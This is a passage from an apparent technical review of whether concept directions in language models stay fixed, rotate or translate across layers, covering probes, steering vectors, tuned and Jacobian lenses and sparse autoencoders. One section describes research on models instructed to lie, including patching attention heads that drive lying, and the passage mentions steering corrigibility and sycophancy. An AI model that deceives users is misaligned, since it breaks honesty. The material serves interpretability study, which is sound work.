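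A cosine of 0.828 is an angle of about 34 degrees, which is smaller than the sharpest turns inside the zones but still large for one layer. If the next three layers each turned the direction by the same amount, always towards new dimensions, the cosine with the settled direction would fall to 0.47. Henry did not measure what happens in those layers or whether the settled direction lasts until the output.

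The one-layer cosine rose from 0.814 for a concept's first zone to 0.905 for its fourth, although only 12 zones contributed to the last figure. The additive example produces the same rise even though its directions don't settle, so the rise could, but need not, mean that directions settle as the model finishes building the concept.

Henry also tested whether the layer just after a zone is a better place to remove a concept than another layer at a similar depth. The layer after the zone did better in 263 of 493 pairings, or 53.3 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance. In most pairings, at least one comparison layer was inside a zone, where the direction was supposedly still turning. In a separate test of reading, with 102 pairings from six models, directions estimated just after a zone separated new passages no more reliably than those estimated at the zone's peak. Low cosines inside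 a zone therefore don't imply that a direction estimated there is worse for that layer.

### Corrections in the second version

Both of Henry's papers are preprints by an independent researcher. The first versions appeared in May 2026, and the second versions corrected or withdrew many claims in August. The mean entry-exit cosine rose from 0.233 to 0.285 because Henry used the same averaging method throughout. The one-layer cosine fell from 0.942 to 0.828 when Henry separated out the comparisons of the last layer with itself.

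The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* claimed that the settled direction stayed stable through the remaining layers. Henry withdrew the claim because the experiment had measured only one step. The first version also described a rule that located the end of a zone by a drop in rotation, but the software never used that rule. For one concept, exfiltration, about 72 per cent of the passage pairs had reversed labels, so Henry extracted its directions again.

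The entry-exit cosines remain low in every model after these corrections, but the original account of what happens after a zone had to be revised. Henry therefore has much stronger evidence that the direction changes than that it stops changing at some point.

### Whether sampling error could look like rotation

Experimenters estimate a direction from a limited number of examples, so two estimates of the same direction will differ. If the error is large enough, a direction that stays the same across layers can seem to rotate.

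Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the true means of the two groups are 10 apart, and each activation has independent random noise with variance 1 in every dimension. The mean of n examples from one group has noise with variance 1/n in each dimension, so the difference between the two groups' means has noise with variance 2/n. Over all 4,096 dimensions, the noise in the estimated difference has a squared length of about 8,192/n.

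With 250 examples per group, that is 32.8. The squared length of the true difference is 100, so the estimate has a squared length of about 132.8. A second estimate from new examples has the same true part but different noise. In so many dimensions the two noise vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to the true difference, so the dot product of the estimates is about 100. Their expected cosine is therefore

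100 / (100 + 32.8) ≈ 0.75.

With 35 examples per group, the noise has a squared length of 234 and the expected cosine is 0.30. That is close to Henry's average, even though the direction does not change in this calculation. A study with a few dozen examples could therefore report strong rotation that came entirely from sampling noise.

Real activations do not have equal noise in every dimension. If only 400 of the 4,096 dimensions carried noise of variance 1 and the rest carried almost none, the estimates would agree much better:

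| Examples per group | Expected cosine, noise in 4,096 dimensions | Expected cosine, noise in 400 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 125 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Uneven variance also makes individual results less predictable. When a few dimensions contain most of the noise, two noise vectors can overlap by chance, and the cosine can come out well above or below its expected value.

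If both passages in a pair cover the same topic, much of the variation caused by the topic cancels in the subtraction, which reduces the sampling error in each estimated direction. Experimenters also usually run the same passages through every layer. The residual stream carries each passage's peculiarities forward, so the errors at two layers are not independent, and a calculation that assumes independent samples will overstate how much rotation sampling error can produce. In the extreme case where the layers between them add nothing, the two estimates are identical and have a cosine of 1, however few examples there are.

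### Henry's noise floor

Henry measured sampling error directly at the peak layer in seven models from six families by splitting the examples in half and estimating the direction from each half. The average cosine between the two estimates was between 0.966 and 0.975 in each model, with an overall mean of 0.970. Since each half had only about 125 pairs, estimates from all 250 should agree slightly better, at about 0.985. Sampling error at the peak is far too small to account for a cosine of 0.285.

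But the entry-exit cosine does not use the peak layer. It uses the ends of a zone, and where a boundary lies between two peaks, it marks a local minimum of the separation score. For independent examples, the calculation above can be written as

expected cosine = 1 / (1 + 2/(nS²)),

where S is the true separation. The lower the separation, the worse the estimate. The first layer is a particular concern because *The Concept Allocation Zone* describes separation in early layers as generally near zero. Henry acknowledges that noise at the entry layer remains unmeasured.

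By the same formula, if the direction never moved and the exit estimate was as good as one at the peak, sampling error alone would produce a cosine of 0.285 only if the separation at entry were about 27 times lower than at the peak. If the entry and exit estimates were equally noisy, the separation would have to be about 13 times lower at each. Differences that large are conceivable at the first layer, but the separation at a boundary between two peaks can be only slightly lower than at the peaks. Shared passages make sampling error an even less likely explanation. The noise floor therefore removes most of the objection for Henry's data, and repeating the split at the entry layers would show how much remains.

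Gemma 2 2B is an exception even at the peak, where the directions estimated from the two halves of its pairs agreed at only 0.760. Henry fitted a curve of the form 1/(1 + c/n) to such comparisons, the same form that the calculation gives. The typical value of c was 49 for Gemma and 3.3 for a GPT-2 model, so an equally reliable direction took about 15 times as many pairs in Gemma. Henry attributes this to Gemma spreading the contrast between paired passages over more dimensions. The concepts were still readable, since a classifier trained on half the pairs separated the other half well. An apparent rotation in this model could easily come from error in estimating the direction.

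### Directions under honest and lying instructions

Another kind of rotation appears when a model receives different instructions. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave language models true and false statements and told them either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, at each layer, they subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones to get what they call the factuality direction. They then computed the cosine between the honest and lying versions.

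Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, and they also tested an OLMo and a Qwen model. Once true and false statements had separated in the early layers, the two directions were nearly parallel. They began to diverge around layer 9, became perpendicular in the middle layers and ended up nearly opposite. The researchers wrote 156 lying instructions, and the pattern held across a large set of them. It also appeared when they told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when they gave it a role such as a salesperson on commission without telling it to lie.

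To test whether this happened only with truth, Yang and colleagues asked the model whether an object was to someone's left or right. In one condition, the prompt stated the answer from that person's point of view. In the other, the model had to work out how the scene looked to a different person. The left-right directions in the two conditions were again similar in early layers and rotated apart in later ones.

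The results were different for hallucination. The researchers compared questions that the model answered correctly in at least 8 of 10 attempts with questions that it answered incorrectly in at least 8 of 10. For the second group, activations for true and false statements separated less clearly and formed curved patterns in later layers. A single factuality direction is not well defined there, so its cosine with the direction for known facts is weak evidence for or against rotation.

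All these cosines compare two conditions at the same layer, whereas Henry's compare one direction with itself at different layers. The honest direction could stay fixed while the lying direction turns, or both could turn.

### An alternative explanation with two fixed directions

The change from parallel to opposite could even occur if no underlying direction rotated. Suppose the model represents whether a statement is true along one fixed direction, T, and the answer it is about to give along a perpendicular direction, A. Let both have length 1. In the honest condition, true statements lead to the answer "true", so the difference of means is T + kA, where k is the strength of the answer signal. In the lying condition the answers are reversed, and the difference is T − kA. The cosine between the two is

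(1 − k²) / (1 + k²).

Early on, before the model has prepared an answer, k is 0 and the cosine is 1. The cosine falls to 0 when the answer signal is as strong as the truth signal, and to −0.8 when the answer signal is three times as strong. The factuality directions turn from nearly parallel to nearly opposite even though T and A stay fixed. The same account would work for left and right.

This explanation is plausible partly because Yang and colleagues excluded trials in which the model failed to follow the instruction. In the remaining lying trials, the answer was always the reverse of the truth, so the difference of means could not separate the effect of the instruction from that of the answer. Comparing successful lies with failed ones could separate them, because a failed lie gives the true answer under the same instruction. The hallucination results fit this explanation less well. Wrong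 answers there also reverse the truth, so a clear answer signal should have produced a reversed direction. The signal might be weaker when the model is unsure of its answers, but the experiment does not establish this.

### What the patching experiment establishes

Yang and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model responsible for lying. They ran the model on honest prompts but replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with those heads' average outputs from lying runs, a technique called activation patching. Patching most heads on their own had little effect, but patching a handful in the middle layers strongly changed the answer.

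The researchers then patched the most influential heads together, up to 30 at a time. As they added heads, the answers moved further towards lying and the factuality direction rotated further from its honest position. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on the answers or the direction.

The same heads therefore influence both the behaviour and the rotation. This does not show that the rotation makes the model lie, because the heads could write the false answer into the residual stream, which would turn the difference of means, as in the two-direction example. Yang and colleagues conclude only that the behaviour and the rotation have a common cause. Testing whether the rotation itself matters would require changing the factuality direction while leaving the heads' other effects intact.

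The researchers also projected each trial at every layer onto three directions: true versus false statements, honest versus lying instructions, and successful versus failed lies. A classifier used the resulting paths across the layers to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90 per cent accuracy, against 33 per cent by chance. Its accuracy was 77 per cent with lying instructions it had not seen before. The paths began to separate around layer 9, where the factuality directions also began to diverge. Layer-by-layer changes therefore contain usable information about what the model is doing, but the classifier's accuracy does not show that this information depends on rotation.

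### A fixed direction for reasoning and recall

Some training methods assume that a direction stays useful while the model changes. One of them, DiRL, finds a direction that separates reasoning from memorization before reinforcement learning begins, then keeps it fixed to guide the training. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether such a direction stays the same in Qwen3-0.6B, a small 28-layer model, using 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of roughly matched length.

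Before reinforcement learning, a single direction separated the two groups almost perfectly. Nabi estimated the direction again in a published version of the model that had undergone reinforcement learning on maths problems. The cosine between the old and new directions at the same layer averaged 0.453. This cosine was high in the earliest layers, fell to 0.17 near layer 15 and partly recovered later. Probes gave nearly the same average, 0.445. The new directions still separated the groups almost perfectly.

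Like the honest-lying experiment, this one compares the same layer under two conditions, here before and after training. It supports the claim that a concept can stay readable while its estimated direction changes, but it is not evidence of rotation with depth. A rotation of the whole residual stream's coordinates during training is unlikely to explain the change, because it would also have changed the first layer's activations, and those had an average cosine of 0.987 between the original and trained models for the same input.

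The direction may largely reflect mathematical vocabulary, because a classifier that used only the words in each question identified the group with 96 per cent accuracy. Nabi therefore describes it as a separator of these two sets of questions, not as a general direction for reasoning. In the original model, two different directions, the difference of means and the probe direction, separated the groups almost perfectly around layer 15, although the cosine between them was only about 0.75.

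Nabi evaluated each version of the model using directions estimated from that version's own activations. A cosine of 0.453 does not show whether the old direction would still separate maths problems from factual questions after training. DiRL depends on the old direction still doing so, and testing this would require applying that direction, unchanged, to the new activations.

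## The case that the concept persists but its direction must be translated

A concept's direction can change predictably from layer to layer. If researchers know how the layers transform it, they can convert the direction at one layer into its counterpart at another, however low the cosine similarity between the two.

### How a layer transforms a small change

Add a small vector v to a token's vector h as it enters a layer. The layer then produces h + v + f(h + v) instead of h + f(h). For a small enough v,

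f(h + v) ≈ f(h) + Jv,

where J is the Jacobian of f, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the change in one number of the layer's output per unit change in one number of its input. The change that reaches the next layer is therefore

v + Jv = (I + J)v,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The direction stays the same only if Jv is negligible or parallel to v. (If Jv points the opposite way and is longer than v, the direction reverses.) If Jv is perpendicular to v and half as long, the direction turns by about 27 degrees.

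Over several layers the matrices multiply, so a change v at layer m becomes

(I + J(n−1)) … (I + J(m+1)) (I + J(m)) v

at layer n. The product is a translation map between the two layers.

The derivatives depend on h, so each input has its own map, and a single map for all inputs is an approximation. The map also describes the effect of a small change to one token, which a difference of means is not. Inputs with a concept usually differ from inputs without it at several tokens, and attention can bring in information about the concept from the other tokens. The map therefore accounts only for the part of the new direction that the model computed from the old one.

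Probes translate in the opposite direction. A probe with weights w at the next layer responds to the change by

w·(I + J)v = ((I + J)ᵀw)·v,

so the equivalent probe one layer earlier has weights (I + J)ᵀw, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Steering vectors go forward through I + J, and probe weights go back through its transpose. If the layer only rotates vectors, both rules give the same correspondence between directions. If it stretches some directions more than others, they do not, and a researcher who translates a probe as if it were a steering vector will get the wrong answer.

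### A concept that turns through 90 degrees

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and each of three layers rotates it by 30 degrees. A concept that starts along (1, 0) moves to (0.87, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.87), then (0, 1). The cosine between directions at neighbouring layers is 0.87, but between the first and last directions it is 0. Rotating the final activations back by 90 degrees recovers the original ones exactly, so no information about the concept is lost.

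To produce such a turn, a layer has to erase part of the old component as well as add a new one. At the first step it writes 0.5 in the perpendicular direction and −0.13 along the old one. Over three layers, these erasures remove the old component completely.

Accumulation can at first produce the same cosines as rotation. If the layers add only perpendicular vectors, of length 0.58 and then 1.63, the cosine with the starting direction also falls to 0.87 and then to 0.5. But the gap between inputs with and without the concept, measured along the starting direction, stays at 1, whereas in the rotating case it falls to 0.5.

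Projecting later activations onto the early direction therefore distinguishes the two cases. The gap at layer n equals the length of δ(n) times its cosine with the early direction, so it can be calculated from any study that reports both lengths and cosines. For a concept whose entry-exit cosine equals Henry's average of 0.285, the gap would keep its full size only if δ were about 3.5 times as long at the exit as at the entry. Less growth would mean the layers had removed some of the old component.

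A vanished gap rules out pure accumulation, but it doesn't prove that a translation map exists. The layers could have erased the old component and written a new one from information at other tokens. They could also have collapsed several directions into one, which no inverse map could separate again.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens ignores the updates that later layers would add to an activation. The tuned lens, from 2023, approximates their effect by replacing h with

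A(l)h + b(l)

before applying the final normalization and the unembedding. The matrix A(l) and the vector b(l) are the translator for layer l. The vector allows for updates that are not zero on average, and the matrix allows for a change of direction.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes training one translator per layer on frozen models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each translator started as the identity, and training brought its predictions closer to those of the model's last layer. The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens at intermediate layers, and it removed much of the logit lens's systematic bias. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens's average prediction differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most depths. For comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models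 tested differed by 0.0068 bits.

The researchers then used each translator at layers it was not trained for. In Pythia 12B, a translator usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest loss, and the loss grew with distance. Transfer was also worse between layers whose activations had less similar covariance matrices, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Neighbouring layers therefore need nearly the same translation, which fits the evidence for local persistence.

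The training target matters because a translator can learn to compute things that the model does not. These translators were trained to reproduce the model's own predictions, so extracting information that the model ignores would not have reduced their training loss. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trained similar lenses on the true probabilities of the next token, which were known because the researchers had generated the sequences. The paper warns that such a lens may reveal mechanisms the model doesn't use.

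As a further check, the tuned-lens researchers found the directions that most affected the lens's output and removed them from the model's activations. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, which makes it less likely that the translators had introduced features that the model does not use.

Still, a translator is large. With 4,096 dimensions, its matrix has about 16.8 million entries. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) calculates that a full set of translators, covering attention and perceptron outputs as well as the residual stream, has nearly half as many parameters as the model it interprets. The tuned lens also translates only to the last layer and only with respect to the next token, so a difference that doesn't affect the prediction can disappear in translation.

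### Matching features between layers

Sparse autoencoders allow a more detailed comparison. An autoencoder trained at one layer computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), and then h ≈ W_dec z + b_dec,

where σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so feature 300 at one layer has no connection to feature 300 at the next. They have to work out which features correspond.

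Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired autoencoder features one to one between layers of Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, with about 16,000 features per layer. Their method chooses the pairing that minimizes the total squared difference between the autoencoders' weights, so it needs no text. Because activation vectors get longer with depth, the researchers first rescaled each feature by the threshold at which it switches on.

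They then asked another language model whether the published descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. Almost none did in the first layers, but the share rose after layer 10. From layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity of meaning declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

The failure in early layers may be partly an artefact of the choice of autoencoders. The autoencoder at layer 2 used 141 features per token on average, and the one at layer 3 used 59, so a one-to-one pairing could not have worked well. When the researchers chose autoencoders with more similar numbers of active features, the pairing predicted the next layer's activations better.

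In another test, Balagansky and colleagues skipped a layer and used the pairing to build its output. They took each feature's strength before the skipped layer and applied it to the paired direction after that layer. From layer 10 onwards, the model lost little accuracy. But it did at least as well when they reconstructed the earlier activation with its original directions. So the experiment gives no reason to prefer the new directions to the old ones across a single layer.

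Matching features by the similarity of their directions can miss the changes that a translation map is supposed to handle. In the two-dimensional example, comparing the first layer directly with the last would classify the rotated concept as a new feature. Comparing neighbouring layers and linking the matches would track the concept through the full 90-degree rotation.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, link matches in this way. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they find the most similar direction in three places: the residual stream before the layer, the attention output and the perceptron output. Their classification depends on where the similarity is high:

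| Residual stream before the layer | Attention or perceptron output | Likely origin of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Inherited from the previous layer |
| High | High | Inherited and then modified |
| Low | High | New at this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by similar directions |

The researchers checked these origins in Gemma 2 2B by recording which of the matched features were active on the same token. Up to about layer 5, many active features had no active predecessor. Inherited features became more common from layer 16, and fewer features came from the perceptron alone after layer 18. Later layers seem to create fewer new features than middle ones.

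They also removed a matched predecessor from the activations and measured whether the later feature switched off. Removing the most similar predecessor worked much better than removing a random one of the five most similar, so similarity of direction is some evidence of causation. The effect was smaller when a predecessor in another part of the layer was also active, which suggests that many features have more than one source.

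Even when each match in a chain joins two similar directions, the concept may change slightly at every step, so the ends of the chain can differ greatly in meaning. One chain led back from a particle physics feature at layer 24 to about layer 7, and the meaning shifted along the way from experiments and measurements to theory.

Features in other transformers can be much more specific to a layer. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied the method to Geneformer, which processes records of gene activity in single cells. Only 2 to 3 per cent of features matched one at the next layer, and 98.2 per cent of the first layer's features appeared in at most three layers. The directions may change faster in that model, but two autoencoders can also divide similar activations into different features. A fair baseline would be the match rate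 between two autoencoders trained on the same layer.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for several layers at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the design in 2024. It reads the activations of all the chosen layers together and computes a single list of feature strengths z. It then reconstructs each layer separately:

h(l) ≈ W(l)z + b(l).

In a crosscoder, a feature has one strength across all layers but its own direction at each layer, given by its column in W(l). These directions can be at any angle to one another, so a crosscoder could represent the rotating concept as a single feature with four directions.

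The drawback is that crosscoders assume features persist across layers, which is what one might want to show. Laptev and colleagues describe them as ensuring persistent features by design. The shared strength z means that the model's activations vary together along a feature's directions at different layers across the training text. This could happen because one layer computes its direction from the previous one, or because both respond separately to the same words. The column lengths are more informative, since a feature whose column is near zero at some layer is effectively absent there.

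### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, obtains its translation from the model's own derivatives. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, give its definition. Write M(l) for the lens's matrix at layer l, h(l, p) for the activation at layer l and token position p, and L for the last layer. Then

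M(l) = average over texts and positions p of Σ ∂h(L, p′)/∂h(l, p),

where the sum runs over p and every later position p′. The matrix gives the average effect of a small change at layer l on the final activations, including its effect on later tokens through attention. With a single token, it would be the average of the product of (I + J) matrices from layer l to the end.

If u is the unembedding direction for a word, the word's direction at layer l is M(l)ᵀu. This applies the transpose rule for probes across all the remaining layers at once. With the final normalization held fixed, a small change in this direction increases the word's score more, on average, than a change of the same size in any other direction. The logit lens uses the identity in place of M(l), which leaves u unchanged.

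The lens requires no training, so it cannot be fitted to produce agreement between layers. Its weakness is that averaging across texts can cancel out real effects. If a layer turned a direction 90 degrees left in half of all texts and 90 degrees right in the rest, the average matrix would be zero, even though the direction had a large effect every time. The lens also describes only small changes, while steering often uses large ones. Finally, it starts from directions for single words, so a concept such as honesty would need its own readout direction at the last layer.

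### Risk-taking directions that rotate together

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compared concept directions across layers and with one another. The researchers built steering vectors for risk-taking in nine ways and tested them on four chat models with 28 to 34 layers. Some vectors came from descriptions of adventurous people, some from instructions to take risks, and some from the model's own choices in a card game. They estimated each vector separately at each of several middle layers.

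The absolute cosine between a vector and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5. At eight layers, it was close to chance in all four models. The exception was a direction for a risk-seeking persona, whose cosine stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 over much longer distances.

The relations between vectors at the same layer were much more stable. The kinds of vector being compared explained 60 per cent of the variation in cosine between pairs, while depth explained only another 4.5 per cent. For example, the cosine between the two directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. The researchers warn against averaging each vector over layers before comparing vectors, because this mixes directions that are almost perpendicular. In their data, averaging before rather than after the comparison changed the cosines by a factor of about eight.

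A rotation shared by all the vectors would explain this stability, as the translation view predicts. The vectors that affected the models' choices were nearly perpendicular to those that affected their answers to questionnaires, but this is weak evidence for a shared rotation, because unrelated directions would be nearly perpendicular at every layer even without one. The high cosines within a group are better evidence, because each vector changed direction while staying close to the others in its group. These cosines rose through the first half of the network before levelling off, so a pure rotation cannot describe the whole change.

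Estimation error may have lowered some of the cosines between layers. One vector came from only 16 game boards per group, whereas the persona vector averaged over 120 generated responses per group. Error alone would not explain a steady decline with distance unless the errors became less alike with distance too. The stable relations are compatible with translation but do not establish it, because the study did not fit a map between layers. Similar descriptions would give similar directions at every layer even if each layer computed them afresh from the text.

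### Whether a flexible map can make any two layers agree

The main objection to translation is that a sufficiently flexible map always exists. Suppose an experimenter has directions for 17 concepts at each of two layers with 4,096 dimensions. If the first layer's directions are linearly independent, some linear map sends all 17 exactly to their counterparts, even if the second set is random. A perfect fit on the concepts used to build the map therefore provides no evidence about the model.

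One reply is to restrict the map to a rotation. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can fit exactly only if the concepts have the same angles to one another at both layers. This requirement is weak when most concept directions are nearly perpendicular, because a rotation can then closely align even two unrelated sets. The stronger reply is to test the map on concepts that were not used to fit it. This requires fitting the map on many concepts, because 17 directions do not determine where a rotation should send an eighteenth that is perpendicular to all of them.

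Murphy and Brostow ran a test of this kind between different models. They used the Jacobian lens to give each word a direction in each of 17 language models from five families, and fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words. They then rotated the directions of 300 other words, none sharing a stem with those 6,000, from one model into the other.

To score the result, they steered the second model with the rotated direction and recorded the effect on about 2,500 other words. Steering towards "dog", for instance, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They compared these side effects with those of the second model's own direction for the same word:

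| Map between models | Rank correlation at mid-depth | Rank correlation in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation achieved 92 per cent of the linear map's score, so the map's extra flexibility added little. The shuffled pairs show that the agreement did not come from the fitting procedure.

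Murphy and Brostow also repeated the test with the words' unembedding directions, without carrying them back through the layers. Even with the best linear map, the correlation was 0.68 at both depths, and only 0.44 to 0.48 about a quarter of the way through the network. At that depth, directions from the Jacobian lens gave correlations of 0.85 to 0.86. A word's direction at the last layer is therefore a poor substitute for its direction early in the network, at least for predicting the effects of steering.

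The rotations also carried over to models that process images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures. Adding the result to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photo of a dog made the model report an elephant. In tests with two copies of a photo side by side, changing the representation of one half made the model report the new object in that half alone 92 per cent of the time.

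Qwen3-VL was trained on text as well as images, so the researchers also tried 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. The rotated vectors raised the score of the intended class in every pairing, but only 23 per cent as much as the classifier's own vectors did. About two thirds of the increase went equally to related classes, so the correspondence was partial and often not specific to the object.

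These maps connect separately trained models, which have no coordinates in common. Layers of the same model share coordinates, so a map between layers also has to predict the directions of held-out concepts better than the identity does. Otherwise, the original direction would have worked just as well. A stricter test uses the model's derivatives and requires no fitting. An experimenter could multiply a concept's direction at layer 10 by the average derivative of layer 20 with respect to layer 10, then compare the result with the direction measured at layer 20. Close agreement for many concepts would be strong evidence that the model computes the later direction from the earlier one.

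## Whether a direction found at one layer works at another

Three experiments can help determine whether a concept's direction stays fixed, rotates or needs translating between layers. An experimenter can train a probe at layer m and use it to read activations at a later layer n, or extract a vector at m and steer with it at n. They can also add a vector at m and compare the resulting change at n with the concept's direction estimated there.

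| Experiment | Fixed direction | Rotating direction | Translatable direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read at n with a probe from m | Works even at distant layers | Gets worse with distance | Gets worse, but translating the probe repairs it |
| Steer at n with a vector from m | Works as well as layer n's own vector | Works less well | Works once translated |
| Add at m and measure the change at n | The change keeps its direction | The change turns | The change turns into layer n's own direction |

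The last two columns show the same outcome for an untranslated direction, so only an experiment that includes a translated direction can distinguish between them.

### Reading with a probe from another layer

A probe can fail at another layer even if its direction still works. Suppose that, along the probe's direction, activations for inputs without the concept lie at 0 and those for inputs with it lie at 10, with the threshold at 5. If the layers in between add 20 to every activation along that direction, the groups move to 20 and 30, and the old probe labels every input as positive. A fair test should refit the threshold, or check only whether inputs with the concept score higher than those without it.

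*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a similar test between models, in which a probe trained on one layer of a base model was applied unchanged to the same layer of models derived from it. As the title says, the probes transferred although the direction had rotated. This is further evidence that a probe can work despite a low cosine, but it does not show whether probes transfer between layers.

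The logit lens tests transfer between layers because it applies the last layer's readout to earlier ones. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used it on five kinds of prompt with one-word answers, such as sums and capital cities. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the lens never ranked the correct answer first at layers 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. In three larger models, accuracy stayed at zero for the first 70 to 80 per cent of the network.

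Classifiers trained separately for each layer of Gemma were all more than 93 per cent accurate. The comparison with the lens is uneven because the lens selects from about 256,000 tokens and the classifiers select from far fewer options. Still, information about the answer was available long before the last layer's readout could decode it.

### Steering with a vector from another layer

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours and added them to the model's activations at every token after the user's prompt. When they applied each vector at the layer it came from, the effect in the 7B chat model was largest around layer 13 of 32.

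The effect depended on the behaviour. At layer 13 of the 13B model, adding the vector for corrigibility, a willingness to accept changes by developers, raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy, adding the vector lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

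The researchers then added the layer-13 vector at other layers, and it still changed the model's answers. Its effect was larger at some earlier layers than at layer 13, and it dropped steeply around layer 17. The paper plots these results for each behaviour but doesn't give the numbers. It concludes that the direction is a general representation of the behaviour and not specific to one layer.

The vector's success at earlier layers may show only that it survives to later ones, not that the earlier layers themselves represent the behaviour in that direction. A vector added at layer 8 travels along the residual stream, so unless the next layers erase it, layer 13 receives much the same vector as if the experimenter had added it there. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for and against refusal separated suddenly at layer 10, so earlier layers may have had no clear refusal direction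 to match.

The drop around layer 17 has at least two explanations besides a change of direction. One is that Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer, although the residual stream generally grows with depth, so after normalization the same vector shifts the activations less in later layers. This could also explain why the vector worked so well at some earlier layers.

The other explanation is that the vector is added too late. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by layer 17 the model has already used the information for further processing. Their layer sweep supports this, since each layer's own vector also lost effect in later layers. If a later layer's own vector fails there, we can infer little about the direction of a vector from another layer that fails there too.

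*Line of Sight* (2025) reports a clearer case of intervening too late, in a model that answers questions about images. The researchers added vectors to the image tokens and found that vectors of the same size had less effect in deeper layers. They then replaced all the image tokens' activations with zeros at one layer at a time. In early layers this severely damaged the model's answers, but after layer 12 it had almost no effect on their coherence. By then the necessary image information seems to have already moved to the text tokens, so adding a vector in any direction to the image tokens would have little effect.

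Comparing a vector from another layer with the destination layer's own vector can separate the effects of timing and direction. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) made one such comparison at the very end of a network in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector for each layer, one layer at a time, rewarding correct answers to maths problems.

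When the vector trained for the output of the Qwen model's second-to-last layer was added after the last layer instead, it lost part of its benefit but did about as well as the vector trained for that position. The result was similar in the Llama model. The loss therefore came mostly from bypassing the last layer's computation. These vectors were moved by only one layer, so the results don't show how well vectors work when moved further.

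### What an added vector becomes

Sinii and colleagues also followed each vector through the network. For a vector added at layer i, they ran the model with and without it and subtracted the activations at every later layer l. This gives the change Δ for each token, which they compared with two other vectors:

- the average Δ at layer l over many inputs, to see whether the change points the same way for different tokens
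- the vector that they had trained separately at layer l, to see whether the early vector turns into the later one.

In the Qwen model, the average cosine with the mean change was at least 0.8 one layer after the vector was added. It then fell gradually, staying above 0.3, and rose again in the later layers. In the Llama model, the average cosine was lowest in the middle of the network.

These numbers measure agreement between tokens at the same layer, not agreement with the vector that the researchers added. The average change could turn 90 degrees from that vector without lowering the numbers, as long as every token's change turned with it. A single translation map could therefore work for all inputs, though only roughly where the cosine is close to 0.3.

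The cosine with the later layer's own vector dropped quickly to nearly zero. The early vector therefore did not turn into the one trained at the later layer, contrary to the simplest version of the translation view. But these vectors came from reinforcement learning, not from a difference of means. Any vector that raised the score would do, so training could have produced a different solution at each layer.

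Sinii and colleagues tested whether training could have found different directions that worked as well. They trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither performed as well as the original, so the direction mattered. They conclude that vectors at different layers work through different mechanisms.

Their measurements at the last layer complicate this conclusion. In the Qwen model, vectors added at any of the earlier layers produced average changes at the last layer that had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. These changes formed two groups, one for layers 0 to 17 and the other for layers 18 to 26. The last layer's own vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with them.

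Two perpendicular vectors added at one layer can have the same effect on the model's final output if later layers discard the difference between them. For example, if a later layer passes on only the sum of two numbers, adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) changes its output in the same way. Comparing directions at an intermediate layer can therefore miss that they have the same effect on the final output.

### Readability as a predictor of steering

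Billa tested whether the logit lens can predict at which layers steering will work. For each concept and layer, Billa computed a steering vector by taking the mean activation for prompts with a chosen answer and subtracting the mean for prompts with other answers. Billa then added the vector at that layer and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose. The predictor was the share of prompts for which the lens's top prediction at that layer was correct.

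The main test used 24 families of prompts with two possible answers each, in five models. Families with higher peak lens accuracy were easier to steer (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). Within a concept, steering also tended to work better at layers where lens accuracy was higher (correlations of 0.63 to 0.92).

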